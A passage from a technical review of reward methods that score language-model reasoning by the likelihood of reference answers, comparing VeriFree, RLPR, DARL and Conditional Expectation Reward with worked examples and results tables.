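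If other tokens follow, the weights can turn a correct ranking into a wrong one. Suppose the reference is "No" followed by a nine-token reason. A sound trace leads the model to start with "Quantum physics", so "No" gets only 0.30, but each token of the reason gets 0.56. A weaker trace leads the model to start with "No", which gets 0.80, but each token of the reason gets 0.50. These are the numbers from the table above, except that the sound trace is now B. The plain mean ranks the sound trace first, by 0.534 to 0.530. R3 ranks it second, by 0.522 to 0.544, because it treats the opening word as the critical token.

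The earlier reference "The pressure increases fourfold" shows a milder version. One trace was sound but led the model to expect "rises", one reached no answer, and one wrongly concluded that the pressure doubles. The probability of "increases" varies across these traces almost as much as that of "fourfold". With a sharpness of 2 and no clipping, R3 gives the two words weights of 0.33 and 0.34 respectively, so the choice of synonym counts almost as much as the number. The sound trace scores 0.61 and the wrong one 0.60, while a plain mean gives a tie.

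Differences in wording can be expected to show up in just a few highly variable tokens, because the trainer inserts the reference one token at a time. Once "increases" is in place, the model should mostly stop predicting the grammar of some other sentence. The penalty for a different phrasing then falls mainly on the tokens where the two versions differ, and a weight based on variation is designed to pick out such tokens.

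In the paragraph that Xu and colleagues examined, the three most variable tokens were "gives", "existing" and a period. They regard these as signs of good reasoning, and the weights produced the right order in that example. But another expert could have written "presents" for "gives" or "previous" for "existing". The tokens may have varied because some traces planned the right edit, because some led towards the expert's phrasing, or for both reasons.

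In a short-answer example from Wang and colleagues, a model trained with RLPR's reward was asked when Louis Braille died, and its reasoning trace gave the answer as "March 6, 1852". The reference was just "1852", which had a probability of 0.04 after this trace, compared with 0.31 from a supervised model that did no reasoning. The trace had the right year but led towards a full date. The example is imperfect because that date was wrong. Braille died on January 6, and another model gave the year a probability of 0.50 after a trace with the correct full date. Still, weighting the reference tokens can do little here, because the reference contains almost nothing besides the year.

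R3 could reduce or increase the overall penalty on wording, depending on how often tokens vary for each reason and, as with rule-based checkers, on whether the preferred phrasing accompanies weaker reasoning.

Xu and colleagues measured the overlap between the models' answers and the references with ROUGE-L, which is based on the longest sequence of words that two texts share in the same order. On ParaRev, the overlap rose from 56.4% before training to 61.7% with the full method, compared with 77.2% for a model they rewarded directly for word overlap. On RaR-Medicine, it rose from 18.5% to 22.1%. The full method therefore did not train the model to simply copy the references, and some of the increase may reflect better content. But low overlap in the final answers doesn't show that training avoided penalizing sound reasoning that led to different wording.

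The team also tested the model trained on RaR-Medicine on HealthBench, a separately constructed set of medical questions where matching the phrasing of RaR-Medicine's references should help little. The score rose from 48.7 to 49.3, and a smaller model's rose from 42.8 to 44.9. This suggests that some of the improvement is real, though slight for the larger model.

The win rates on ParaRev are weaker evidence about wording. The judge model was told to list the expert's changes in content, structure and language, and to choose the revision that best reflected them, so a model could gain by learning the expert's phrasing. FinQA's short numerical answers leave little room for rewording, and faster learning could come from picking up either the reasoning or the phrasing.

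An experiment with different references does not separate the two either. When Xu and colleagues replaced the human references with answers from Claude Sonnet 4.6, the win rate fell from 63.7 to 57.4 on ParaRev and from 57.6 to 55.1 on RaR-Medicine. The new references differed in both wording and quality, and they were not much better than the untrained model's own answers, with win rates of 58.9 and 56.5. A cleaner test would be to reword each reference without changing its meaning and check whether R3 still ranked the traces in the same order. Yang and colleagues warn more generally that a single target may cover only some of the acceptable answers. Averaging R3 over several references would make it less dependent on any one phrasing, but Xu and colleagues leave that to future work.

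## 2025 to 2026: scoring against a set of equivalent references

Storing several phrasings of the reference answer is the obvious way to make a reference-likelihood reward less dependent on any one of them. A few research teams tried this in 2025 and 2026. It helped slightly on short mathematical answers and added about one or two points on factual questions that require a search. It remains largely untested on long prose answers, where it should matter most.

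### The ideal reward and its finite substitute

Without VeriFree's assumption that only one string is correct, the reward for a trace z is

R(z) = Σ π(y|x,z), summed over every answer y that is equivalent to the reference y*

This sum is paraphrase marginalization. It equals the probability that the model answers correctly after the trace, however it phrases the answer. The probabilities can be added because the model writes only one answer, so the wordings are mutually exclusive. But each wording must include the end-of-answer marker. Otherwise the probability of "No" would include the probability of "No, quantum physics is not deterministic", and the sum would count that sentence twice.

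Nobody can list every correct wording, so a trainer has to use a finite set. The summed probability of the wordings in the set is lower than the ideal reward by the total probability of the correct wordings left out. The sum still ranks two traces correctly unless the better trace loses more reward than the other and the difference exceeds its lead under the ideal reward.

In the earlier example about quantum physics, sound trace A leads to a correct answer with probability 0.95 and muddled trace B with probability 0.55, so A leads by 0.40. With "No" as the only reference, A's shortfall is 0.85 and B's is 0.10. The difference of 0.75 is larger than A's lead, so B wrongly scores higher than A.

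| References in the set | Reward for A | Reward for B |
|---|---|---|
| "No" | 0.10 | 0.45 |
| "No" and "Quantum physics is not deterministic." | 0.95 | 0.55 |
| "No", "It is not." and "No, it isn't." | 0.10 | 0.45 |

Adding one wording restores the right order. The last set is larger but has no effect, because the model never produces its two extra wordings. A set therefore needs the phrasings the model is likely to produce, not just more phrasings.

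### Sum, mean or maximum

A trainer can add up the probabilities in the set, average them or keep only the largest. When the set contains both of the model's correct wordings, A scores higher than B under all three rules. The sums are 0.95 for A and 0.55 for B, the averages are 0.475 and 0.275, and the largest probabilities are 0.85 and 0.45.

The mean is the sum divided by the number of references, and that number is the same for every trace of a question. GRPO therefore computes the same advantages from the sum and the mean. VeriFree does not rescale its rewards, so averaging over ten references would shrink a question's update to a tenth of what the sum gives, and questions with many recorded wordings would influence training less.

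Taking the maximum can rank a worse trace above a better one when the better trace divides its probability between correct wordings. A trace that gives a probability of 0.45 to each of two correct wordings leads to a correct answer 90% of the time but scores 0.45. A trace that gives 0.50 to one correct wording and the rest to wrong answers scores 0.50, although it leads to a correct answer only half the time.

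None of this applies directly to the mean token probability that Yu and colleagues use as a reward, because that number measures how well a reference fits the trace, not how likely the model is to write that reference. The next table adds the reference "The pressure rises fourfold" to the earlier example, where the stored answer was "The pressure increases fourfold". The probability of "rises" is 0.9 after the sound trace, 0.4 after the undecided one and 0.02 after the wrong one.

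| Trace | Sum of the two answers' probabilities | Mean token probability, "increases" | Mean token probability, "rises" | Sum of the two means |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 1.58 |
| Undecided | 0.18 | 0.64 | 0.61 | 1.25 |
| Wrong | 0.015 | 0.68 | 0.46 | 1.14 |

The sums of the means exceed 1, so they can't be probabilities. The wrong trace gets 1.14 even though it leads to one of the two correct answers only 1.5% of the time, largely because the sum counts the easy words "The pressure" twice. Comparing traces removes the credit they all share, so the sum of the means can still rank them sensibly, as it does here. But it measures average fit, which has no fixed relation to the chance of a correct answer. The maximum is a more natural choice for a measure of average fit, since it scores each trace by the wording that fits it best. It gives the sound trace 0.90 and the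 wrong one 0.68, whereas the two tied under the single reference.

### A direct test on mathematics

Zhou and colleagues tested how adding equivalent answers as references affects VeriFree. They first trained an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with a rule-based checker on MATH-12k, a set of competition problems, and had it answer the same problems. They used Math-Verify to compare its answers with the references and added the ones it accepted as further references. They then trained two 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 models with VeriFree, one with the original references and one with the extended sets, and compared them on GSM8K, MATH-500, Minerva Math and OlympiadBench.

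The extended sets brought "slight performance improvements", which the paper shows only in a chart. Zhou and colleagues conclude that relying on a single reference is a minor limitation of their method. They do not say how they combined the references, so the experiment doesn't show whether adding, averaging or taking the maximum works best.

One would expect a small gain on competition problems. Most of their answers are short numbers or formulas, and a model soon learns how the dataset writes them, so the reference wording already gets most of the probability of a correct answer. If its share is 0.95 after one trace and 0.90 after another, scoring against every correct wording would raise the rewards by only 5% and 11%.

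The model that supplied the answers for the sets had already trained on these problems with a rule-based checker, which rewards phrasings that rules can recognize. Math-Verify then discarded any correct answer it could not parse. The sets therefore probably lacked the unusual wordings that scoring against a single reference penalizes most.

In prose, the share can vary far more between traces, so there is more to gain from using a set. But the set will also cover much less of what a model might write. Even Dreyer and Marcu's billions of translations per sentence did not cover what independent translators wrote. With ten stored wordings of a sentence, the reward may still depend on whether a trace happens to lead towards one of them.

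The closest evidence on prose comes from *BLEUBERI*, which used BLEU as a reward for following instructions. The team first checked how often BLEU agreed with people who had chosen between two replies to the same prompt. Agreement rose with the number of references, reaching 74.2% with five, but was above 72% with a single reference from a strong model such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet. With a single reference from a very small Qwen model, agreement was 60.9%, lower than the 65.1% achieved without any reference by always choosing the longer reply.

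A model trained with five references did better than most of the models trained with only one of them. However, the references were replies from different language models, and they differed in content as well as wording, so the improvement may come from covering more acceptable answers, not more phrasings of one answer. BLEU also pools its references, so a reply can get credit by combining pieces of several.

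### Sets drawn from the model's own answers

Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agentic Reasoning with Retrieval via Synthetic Semantic Information Gain Reward*, came close to the ideal sum when training models that search for documents before answering. Their method samples several answers with the retrieved documents and several without them. It groups answers that imply each other, as in the calculation of semantic entropy, so "Einstein" and "He is Albert Einstein" are in the same group. It then adds up the full probabilities of the answers in the group that matches the reference. The reward for a search is the logarithm of this sum with the documents minus the logarithm of the sum without them.

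Rewarding any fall in semantic entropy instead would also have rewarded a model for becoming confident in a wrong answer. The full method, which includes credit for individual searches, improved average accuracy by up to 5.4% over strong baselines. Training also kept a separate exact-match reward for the final answer, so it still penalized some correct answers for their wording.

In May 2026, the same team extended the idea to questions without a stored answer. Hu, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Induced Outcome Potential*, take the references from the model's own answers:

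1. The model attempts each question four times, with up to five turns of reasoning and searching per attempt.
2. The trainer clusters the final answers by meaning, as for semantic entropy.
3. Each cluster c gets a weight q(c), proportional to m(c) · exp(r(c)). Here m(c) is the cluster's share of the four answers, and r(c), between 0 and 1, measures how well the retrieved documents support it.
4. Up to three answers from the cluster serve as references. After every turn, the trainer computes the cluster's support, which is the average score of these references given everything so far.
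5. The reward for a turn is q(c) times the change in the logarithm of the support, where c is the cluster of the answer that this attempt eventually gave.

The final turn earns an additional reward based on q(c). Since the reward for a turn is a difference of logarithms, an equally weighted mean and a sum over the same references give identical results.

One of Hu and colleagues' examples is a question about the birthday of Zeinab Jammeh's husband. The cluster contains "25 May 1965" and "May 25, 1965", and its weight is 0.70. We can use the scores they list for each wording to work out the effect of having a single reference. The rewards below leave out the addition for the final answer.

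| References | First search | Second search | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "25 May 1965" | −2.61 | +0.24 | +3.48 |
| "May 25, 1965" | −1.11 | +0.20 | +2.16 |
| Both | −1.45 | +0.20 | +2.44 |

The penalty for the first search more than doubles if the day comes before the month. Using both references makes the result depend less on that order, but the penalty is still unfair because the first search had already found the husband's name.

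The paper's formulas use the probability of each reference, but the numbers in this example fit a length-adjusted score, the geometric mean of the token probabilities. After the final answer, the two dates score 0.63 and 1.00, which again add up to more than 1. If "25 May 1965" takes eight tokens, its score of 0.63 corresponds to a probability of about 2%. Yu and colleagues had rejected this kind of score because it was too sensitive to synonyms.

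The team trained Qwen3 models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on seven question-answering datasets. The smaller model averaged 36.0% exact match, compared with 35.3% for the better of two other methods that use no stored answers and 37.1% for GRPO with stored answers. The larger model reached 38.8%, the same as GRPO. The team also removed parts of the method from the smaller model's training:

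| Version | Exact match (%) | Token F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 36.0 | 44.5 |
| One reference per cluster | 34.3 | 42.7 |
| Weights without document support | 34.7 | 43.1 |
| One reference, weights without document support | 34.0 | 42.4 |

This is the clearest evidence that several references help in training. Using them raises exact match by 1.7 points in the full method, but by only 0.7 when the weights do not depend on the documents. The gain also varied by dataset, with exact match rising from 32.8% to 36.7% on 2WikiMultiHopQA, whose questions need several searches, and staying at 60.4% on TriviaQA.

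The result may not carry over to references from a dataset. A cluster has at most four answers, many of which may be identical, so the gain comes from very few extra wordings. The model also wrote these wordings itself, while a dataset's reference may be in a style it never uses. Exact match is also a poor test of the benefit because it penalizes rewording.

### Building the set, and what a false paraphrase does

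Sampling answers and checking them, as Zhou and colleagues did, yields wordings that a model uses, but it misses rare ones and any that the checker fails to recognize. A trainer can also ask a language model to rewrite the reference, as Chen and colleagues did to train their judge. But the rewriting model may produce phrasings that the trained model never writes, like the extra wordings in the first table.

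Scoring another reference takes little compute when answers are short. Zhou and colleagues run the model once on each trace and its reference, without generating any text. If the trainer reuses the computation for the trace, another seven-token reference after a 3,000-token trace adds about 0.2% to the number of tokens processed. Ten 300-token references would double that number. Training the model to write each reference takes more compute because it also requires a backward pass. Hu and colleagues' method took 141 seconds per step, compared with 115 for GRPO, mostly because it scored the references after every turn and clustered the answers.

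Checking the set also takes work. Zhou and colleagues' main training run for their smallest model produced about 512,000 responses, all of which a judge model would have had to grade. Adding five references to each of their 61,000 questions would require at least 305,000 checks, so the reduction is modest. But a large model can do these checks before training starts, which leaves the trained model no judge to exploit, although it can still exploit mistakes already in the list.

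Those mistakes can be hard to spot. Zhao, Shi and Shi (2026), in *AutoVerifier*, give the example of 1 + 3.14 and 1 + π. Whether these count as the same answer depends on what the question asks for and how strict the scoring is. Suppose a question demands the exact value and the reference set contains both forms. A trace that gives the exact form a probability of 0.90 and the rounded form 0.05 gets a reward of 0.95, the same as a trace with those probabilities reversed, so the reward no longer favors the exact answer.

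A false paraphrase does further damage under VeriFree, which also trains the model to write the references. Each update would make the rounded answer more likely and increase its contribution to the reward. Sampled sets are especially vulnerable because the wrong answers the checker misses tend to be ones the model already writes often.

When the references come from the model's own answers, an entire cluster can be wrong. Hu and colleagues use document support to counter this. They show that, at the setting they used, a smaller cluster overtakes a larger one only if its support score is higher by more than the natural logarithm of the ratio of their sizes. If three of four attempts give the same wrong answer and the fourth is correct, the correct answer's score must be higher by more than the logarithm of 3, about 1.10. Support scores can differ by at most 1, so document support cannot reverse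 that majority.

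## Early 2026: giving credit to the wording the model itself produced

A stored set of references helps only if it contains the model's wording. Two methods from early 2026, DARL in January and Conditional Expectation Reward in March, start from the answer the model wrote. They use the model's own probabilities, with no judge model or list of paraphrases, to infer whether its answer agrees with the reference. Conditional Expectation Reward has the better results, with average scores 0.5 to 1.9 points above training with a judge. But neither method tests what an answer means, and both can give a wrong answer more credit than a correct paraphrase.

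### DARL's bonus for other wordings

Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *DARL*, keep the reward from RLPR and add a bonus to it. (This is a different Huang from the first author of *From Accuracy to Robustness*.) RLPR, the method of Yu and colleagues, scores a trace by the mean token probability of the reference. DARL also computes the mean token probability of the answer the model wrote. If r* is the reference's score and r the score of the model's answer, the gap is

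Δ = r* − r, or 0 if the model's answer scores higher than the reference

and the reward is

(1 − β) · r* + β · Δ if Δ is at most r*/γ, and (1 − β) · r* otherwise.

The weight β defaults to 0.01 and γ to 10. The bonus therefore grows with the gap until the gap reaches a tenth of the reference's score, then drops to zero.

Huang and colleagues reason that if the model is confident in the reference after a trace and nearly as confident in its own answer, the two answers probably agree. The limit rises with r* so that the model explores other wordings mainly on questions it can already answer. On questions where the reference is improbable, almost any gap exceeds the limit, and only the RLPR part of the reward remains.

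However, similar confidence is weak evidence of similar meaning, because a model that is undecided between two conflicting answers is also about equally confident in both. The table applies the formula to the earlier example, where the reference is "The pressure increases fourfold". After the sound trace, the model predicted "rises", and after the undecided trace, it gave "fourfold" a probability of only 0.25. Suppose the model also gave "twofold" a probability of 0.20 after the undecided trace.

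| Trace | Model's answer | Score of the reference | Score of the model's answer | Bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound | The pressure rises fourfold | 0.680 | 0.900 | 0 |
| Undecided | The pressure increases fourfold | 0.638 | 0.638 | 0 |
| Undecided | The pressure rises fourfold | 0.638 | 0.613 | 0.00025 |
| Undecided | The pressure increases twofold | 0.638 | 0.625 | 0.00013 |

The correct paraphrase after the sound trace gets no bonus, because the model gives it a higher probability than the reference. A reward based on one wording does the most harm in this situation, and DARL does not fix it. After the undecided trace, the wrong answer earns a bonus, while an exact copy of the reference earns none. In effect, the formula rewards the model for writing something slightly less likely than the reference, which keeps its answers varied but has little to do with whether they are correct.

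The bonus is also very small, at most a thousandth of the reference's score with the default settings. For the sound trace, the limit would be 0.0007. So the bonus can decide the order only in groups where the reference scores are almost identical. GRPO would enlarge the effect there, because it divides by the standard deviation, but a filter like RLPR's, which drops questions whose rewards barely vary, would remove many of these groups.

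### A probe with rewritten references

Huang and colleagues also tested directly whether training on one wording makes a model less likely to use others. They had the language model DeepSeek-V3 write three new versions of each reference answer in the training data, with instructions to keep the meaning the same and not add or remove information. They removed duplicates, then checked a random sample of 2,000 rewritten answers by hand and judged them all valid, so the true error rate is probably below about 0.15%.

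At each training step, the researchers sampled eight responses per question, replaced the model's answers with the rewritten ones, and computed the average log-probability of the rewritten answers. They did the same with the original references. The DARL model gave higher probabilities to both than a model trained with RLPR did.

Gupta and Joshi cite DARL for the conclusion that probability rewards still give correct paraphrases too little credit. The probe supports this only indirectly, because the originals became more probable along with the paraphrases. Suppose one model gives the original a probability of 0.20 and a paraphrase 0.05, and another gives them 0.40 and 0.10. Both probabilities are higher in the second model, perhaps because it reasons better, but the original is still four times as likely as the paraphrase. A drop in that ratio would be better evidence that training had reduced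 the model's bias toward one wording.

The rewritten answers are also limited in kind because DeepSeek-V3 received only the answer, not the question. Given "No" and instructed to add nothing, it could not produce "Quantum physics is not deterministic". The probe therefore omits paraphrases that take content from the question, and these are common when the reference is short.

Two sample questions do show the expected difference. On a question about the wavelength of a photon, the reference was 154.55 nm. The RLPR model answered "155 nm" and the DARL model "1.55e-7 m". On a chemistry question, the RLPR model gave the reference exactly, 0.00837 M, and the DARL model wrote 8.37 × 10⁻³ M. Huang and colleagues chose these examples to compare how the models presented their reasoning, and they found the DARL responses clearer.

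They also measured policy entropy, which is high when a model spreads its probability over many possible next tokens. Entropy fell quickly at first with both methods. DARL's stayed higher in the middle of training and then leveled off, while RLPR's slowly rose. But entropy covers the whole response, and a model can vary its reasoning without varying how it words the answer.

### How much of DARL's gain comes from the bonus

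Huang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B and an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the same questions as RLPR. On six reasoning benchmarks, the Qwen model averaged 51.3%, compared with 50.0% for RLPR. Most of the difference came from the 30 questions of AIME 2024, where the Qwen model scored 23.3% and RLPR scored 16.3%. Without AIME 2024, the averages are 56.9% and 56.7%. The Llama model gained 0.1 points.

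The improvement was much larger on seven other tests, which cover logic puzzles, programming and writing. The Qwen model averaged 46.5 with DARL and 37.0 with RLPR, and the Llama model averaged 43.5 with DARL and 37.0 with RLPR. But VeriFree averaged 43.6 with the Qwen model, so RLPR was a weak baseline here. When Huang and colleagues added the bonus to VeriFree, the average rose to 44.8.

An experiment on three of these tests isolates the effect of the bonus. Without it, DARL's reward is the same as RLPR's.

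| Training of Qwen2.5-7B | AutoLogic (puzzles, English) | HumanEval+ (programs) | WritingBench | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLPR, from the main comparison | 31.9 | 59.1 | 67.5 | 52.8 |
| DARL without the bonus | 42.4 | 67.7 | 67.5 | 59.2 |
| Bonus with a fixed limit | 43.0 | 72.0 | 68.2 | 61.0 |
| Bonus with the default settings | 43.9 | 73.2 | 70.9 | 62.6 |
| Weight raised to 0.05 | 43.2 | 67.7 | 69.7 | 60.2 |
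| Weight raised to 0.10 | 46.6 | 68.9 | 68.3 | 61.3 |

The full method scores 9.8 points higher than RLPR, but 6.4 of those points remain without the bonus. RLPR and the version without the bonus use the same reward, so the 6.4 points must come from some other difference in training or testing. The bonus adds the other 3.4 points, approximately. More than half of this comes from HumanEval+, where the gain of 5.5 points equals nine of 164 problems. That gain also disappears when the weight rises from 0.01 to 0.05. A slightly looser limit, with γ at 8, gave the best average, 63.4.

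These tests provide little evidence about equivalent answers. Programming benchmarks run the program, so the wording of the answer hardly matters, and a writing task has many acceptable answers that differ in content. A bonus that keeps a model's output varied could help with both without reducing the penalty on paraphrases. The evidence for DARL is therefore mostly evidence that varied output helps, and it is unclear how a bonus of at most 0.1% of the reward could produce even that effect.

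### Scoring an answer by the traces that lead to it

Xiao and colleagues proposed Conditional Expectation Reward in March 2026. Unlike DARL, which considers one trace at a time, it compares several traces for the same question. An answer earns credit if the traces that lead to it also tend to lead to the reference. If the model's traces ending in "Quantum physics is not deterministic" also make the reference answer "No" likely, the two answers probably express the same conclusion.

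With x as the question, y as the model's answer and y* as the reference, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Sample M traces z₁ to z_M for the question.
2. For each trace, compute π(y|x,zⱼ), the probability of the model's answer after that trace, and π(y*|x,zⱼ), the probability of the reference.
3. Work out how likely each trace is to be the source of the answer. By Bayes' rule, this is π(y|x,zⱼ) divided by the sum of π(y|x,zₖ) over all M traces.
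4. Average the probability of the reference over the traces, using these shares as weights.

The result is the reward:

ρ(y, y*) = Σ π(y|x,zⱼ) · π(y*|x,zⱼ) / Σ π(y|x,zⱼ)

where both sums run over the M traces. The trainer needs only the reference and the model itself, and generates no additional text, because the responses in the rollout group already supply the traces.

Responses that end in the same answer, worded the same way, earn the same reward whatever their reasoning. This corrects a weakness of RLPR, which rewards a wrong answer after a good trace as much as a right one. It also explains why the wrong answer 13 earned 0.313 in the earlier question about multiples of 7. The partial credit came from the probability that the traces leading to 13 still left for 14, not from how close the two numbers are.

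The method works well when traces differ mainly in their conclusions. Suppose that, for the question about quantum physics, trace A concludes that it is not deterministic and trace B concludes that it is.

| Answer | Probability after A | Probability after B | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (the reference) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Quantum physics is not deterministic. | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.41 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.07 |

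The paraphrase scores (0.50 × 0.45 + 0.05 × 0.05) / (0.50 + 0.05), or about 0.41. This matches the reference's score, even though the two share no words, because the same trace leads to both. "Yes" scores 0.07 because it comes almost entirely from trace B, where "No" is improbable.

The result is different for sound trace A and muddled trace B from the discussion of VeriFree.

| Answer | Probability after A | Probability after B | Reward |
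|---|---|---|---|
| No (the reference) | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.39 |
| Quantum physics is not deterministic. | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Yes | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.42 |

The wrong answer now receives three times the reward of the correct paraphrase, and slightly more than the reference itself. "Yes" and "No" both come mostly from the muddled trace, and the formula counts this as agreement between them. Trace B also still receives a higher reward than trace A, 0.37 compared with 0.18 when averaged over the answers that may follow. Under VeriFree the rewards would be 0.45 and 0.10, so Conditional Expectation Reward narrows the gap.

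### Why the total credit stays the same

Xiao and colleagues prove that the expected value of their reward equals the probability that the model writes the reference exactly. They multiply each answer's reward by the answer's probability, which cancels the denominator in the formula and leaves a sum over all possible answers. Since the probabilities of the answers after any one trace add up to 1, the sum reduces to the average probability of the reference.

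The favorable example can serve as a check. The average probabilities of the three answers are 0.25, 0.275 and 0.475. Multiplying each by its answer's reward gives 0.1025, 0.114 and 0.034, which add up to 0.25, the average probability of "No". A reward of 1 for an exact match and 0 otherwise would also average 0.25, all from "No". Under Conditional Expectation Reward, 41% of that total comes from "No", 45% from the paraphrase and 14% from the wrong answer.

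The method thus redistributes credit without adding any. Paraphrase marginalization would give both correct answers a reward of 1, for an average of 0.525. The missing credit does little harm in itself, because training depends on whether an answer earns more or less than the average.

Rearranging the formula shows when it does:

ρ(y, y*) = average of π(y*|x,z) + covariance / average of π(y|x,z)

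The covariance is positive if the traces that make the model's answer more likely also make the reference more likely, and negative if they make the reference less likely. By the theorem, the first term is also the average reward, so an answer receives more than the average reward exactly when the covariance is positive. The reference can never receive less than average, because its covariance with itself is a variance. Xiao and colleagues prove this separately.

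A paraphrase isn't protected in this way, because it competes with the reference for probability within each trace. If all the traces are sound and differ only in phrasing, those that favor the paraphrase make the reference less likely, so the covariance is negative. Suppose the reference is "No", and one trace gives it a probability of 0.90 and the paraphrase 0.05, while another gives them 0.05 and 0.90. Both traces leave 0.05 for the wrong answer, "Yes", so the model is right 95% of the time after either one. Yet "No" earns 0.86, "Yes" earns 0.48, and the correct paraphrase earns 0.09.

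The problem disappears if the phrasing varies within each trace instead. When every trace gives "No" a probability of 0.10 and the paraphrase 0.90, both wordings earn 0.10, so neither is penalized. But a wrong answer that was equally likely after every trace would also earn 0.10. The formula separates right answers from wrong ones only through differences between the traces, and it works best when the traces reach different conclusions.

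### Sixteen answers about quantum physics

The question about quantum physics comes from one of Xiao and colleagues' training examples. The model gave 16 answers in 10 wordings, from "No" to a sentence explaining that nobody can predict the future behavior of a system with complete certainty. All 16 agree with the reference, and Conditional Expectation Reward gave each one a positive reward.

Most of the traces gave the reference a fairly high probability, so the phrasing seems to have varied mostly within traces, which is the favorable case. A single example can't show how common this is, but it is better evidence than invented numbers.

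A response with a positive reward can still be penalized if that reward is below the average for the other responses. Some of the 16 answers earned noticeably less than others, which Xiao and colleagues attribute to those answers being probable after only a few of the traces.

Long answers are especially prone to this. A specific 25-word sentence has a tiny probability after most traces, including those that reach the same conclusion. Its probability is relatively large only after the trace that led to it. That trace then gets nearly all the weight in step 3, so the reward is close to the probability of the reference after that one trace, as in VeriFree. For answers of several sentences, comparing traces probably adds very little unless the trainer scores something other than the full probability of the answer.

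The example also contains no wrong answers. It shows that the reward can recognize paraphrases, but not that it keeps mistakes apart from them.

### Results against rules, VeriFree and a judge

Xiao and colleagues trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, once on 50,000 university-level questions outside mathematics and once on 7,500 competition problems from MATH. They sampled 16 responses per question and used all 16 traces to compute the reward. Their comparison uses the judge from *General-Reasoner*. The table gives averages over six tests, four in mathematics and two on broader knowledge.

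| Reward | General questions, 4 billion | General questions, 8 billion | MATH, 4 billion | MATH, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 30.8 | 38.9 | 30.8 | 38.9 |
| Exact match | 46.5 | 49.5 | 40.5 | 44.7 |
| Rule-based checker | 47.6 | 51.7 | 47.7 | 51.1 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 48.4 | 45.5 | 48.5 |
| Judge model | 47.7 | 51.8 | 45.7 | 50.3 |
| Conditional Expectation Reward | 48.7 | 52.3 | 47.6 | 50.8 |
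| Average of the rule-based reward and Conditional Expectation Reward | 49.0 | 52.5 | 48.2 | 51.4 |

In the MATH results, replacing exact match with rules that recognize equivalent formulas raised the smaller model's average by 7.2 points and the larger model's by 6.4. Conditional Expectation Reward raised them by 7.1 and 6.1 points without such rules. Its expected reward is the same as for exact match, so the improvement must come from how it distributes credit among the answers.

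The gain over exact match may not come entirely from recognizing other wordings. VeriFree rewards only the reference's wording, but its graded score also gives the model something to learn from when no answer matches exactly. It improved on exact match by 5.0 and 3.8 points, and Conditional Expectation Reward added about 2 more points on MATH.

On the general questions, VeriFree did worse than exact match, and Conditional Expectation Reward beat it by about 4 points. This may understate what VeriFree can do. Xiao and colleagues' VeriFree run reached only 58.7% on MMLU-Pro and 29.1% on SuperGPQA, about 5 and 6 points less than Zhou and colleagues got with a model of the same type and size. Conditional Expectation Reward scored 63.8% and 35.2%, almost the same as Zhou and colleagues' VeriFree model. The two papers' figures for the judge differ by less than a point. A likely reason for the VeriFree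 gap is that Zhou and colleagues trained only on very short reference answers, which suit VeriFree best. With 8 billion parameters, Conditional Expectation Reward is 2.5 points ahead of Zhou and colleagues' result on MMLU-Pro, but only 0.4 points ahead on SuperGPQA. Gupta and Joshi warn that scores for the same method also vary between papers because papers use different graders.

The lead over the judge is small, at 1.0 and 0.5 points on the general questions and 1.9 and 0.5 on MATH, although Xiao and colleagues averaged 16 runs of each mathematics test to reduce noise. As in the VeriFree experiments, the broader tests are multiple-choice, so they can't measure how often training penalized correct answers for their wording.

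Averaging the new reward with the rule-based one gave the best result in all four columns, by 0.2 to 0.6 points over Conditional Expectation Reward alone. Xiao and colleagues explain that rules detect mathematical equivalence more reliably, while the graded reward distinguishes between answers that rules reject. Averaging also partly corrects the unfavorable example. If a rule accepts only the bare "No", the reference earns 0.69 and "Yes" earns 0.21, so the reference again scores higher. The correct paraphrase still earns the least, at 0.07, because the rule rejects it and Conditional Expectation Reward gives it a low score.

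### The cost of comparing traces

With 16 answers and 16 traces, the trainer computes 256 answer probabilities per question, plus 16 for the reference. Xiao and colleagues measured how the number of traces in the formula affects training time and the average score of the smaller model on the general data. All runs used four H100 processors.

| Reward | Average score | Training time (hours) |
|---|---|---|
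| Exact match | 46.5 | 45.2 |
| Rule-based checker | 47.6 | 54.7 |
| Judge model | 47.7 | 57.5 |
| VeriFree | 44.9 | 58.7 |
| Conditional Expectation Reward, 1 trace | 46.4 | 47.0 |
| 2 traces | 47.7 | 52.2 |
| 4 traces | 48.0 | 55.6 |
| 8 traces | 48.2 | 59.3 |
| 16 traces | 48.7 | 67.4 |

With one trace, the model's answer cancels out of the formula, so the reward is the probability of the reference after that trace. The model then does no better than with exact match. Going from 1 to 16 traces adds 2.3 points, which is roughly what the comparison contributes. The second trace alone adds 1.3 of those points.

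The full version takes 17% longer than training with the judge. With four traces, it takes slightly less time than the judge, but its lead shrinks to 0.3 points. Training time also depends on more than computing the reward. A rule-based checker needs almost no computing, yet the run that used it took 9.5 hours longer than the one with exact match, possibly because the model wrote longer responses.

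## Late 2025 to autumn 2026: what wrongly rejected answers do to training

How useful the remedies are depends on how much wrongly rejected answers harm training. From late 2025, several research teams measured this harm by deliberately making checkers reject correct answers. The models often learned to avoid the rejections and recovered most of the lost accuracy, but some finished training much less accurate than they were when trained with a perfect checker.

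### An audit that needs no human judge

In September 2026, Xin tested four checker configurations without asking anyone to judge whether two answers were equivalent. The method rewrites a reference answer without changing its mathematical value, for example by adding a final period or turning 1/3 into 12/36. The checker then compares the rewritten answer with the original, and any rejection counts as a false negative. The method ignores the question, which might ask for lowest terms. The audit applied 43 kinds of rewriting to 4,990 reference answers and collected 307,420 verdicts, including some on rewrites that changed the meaning, to test for false positives.

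| Checker | Equivalent rewrites accepted (%) | Largest cause of failures |
|---|---|---|
| String normalizer from *DeepSeekMath* | 95.2 | Spaces and punctuation (50% of failures) |
| Cascade of string, numerical and symbolic comparison | 87.3 | Crashes on unreduced fractions (52%) |
| Math-Verify, default LaTeX setting | 79.9 | Spaces and punctuation (93%) |
| Math-Verify, plain expressions only | 53.8 | Spaces and punctuation (74%) |

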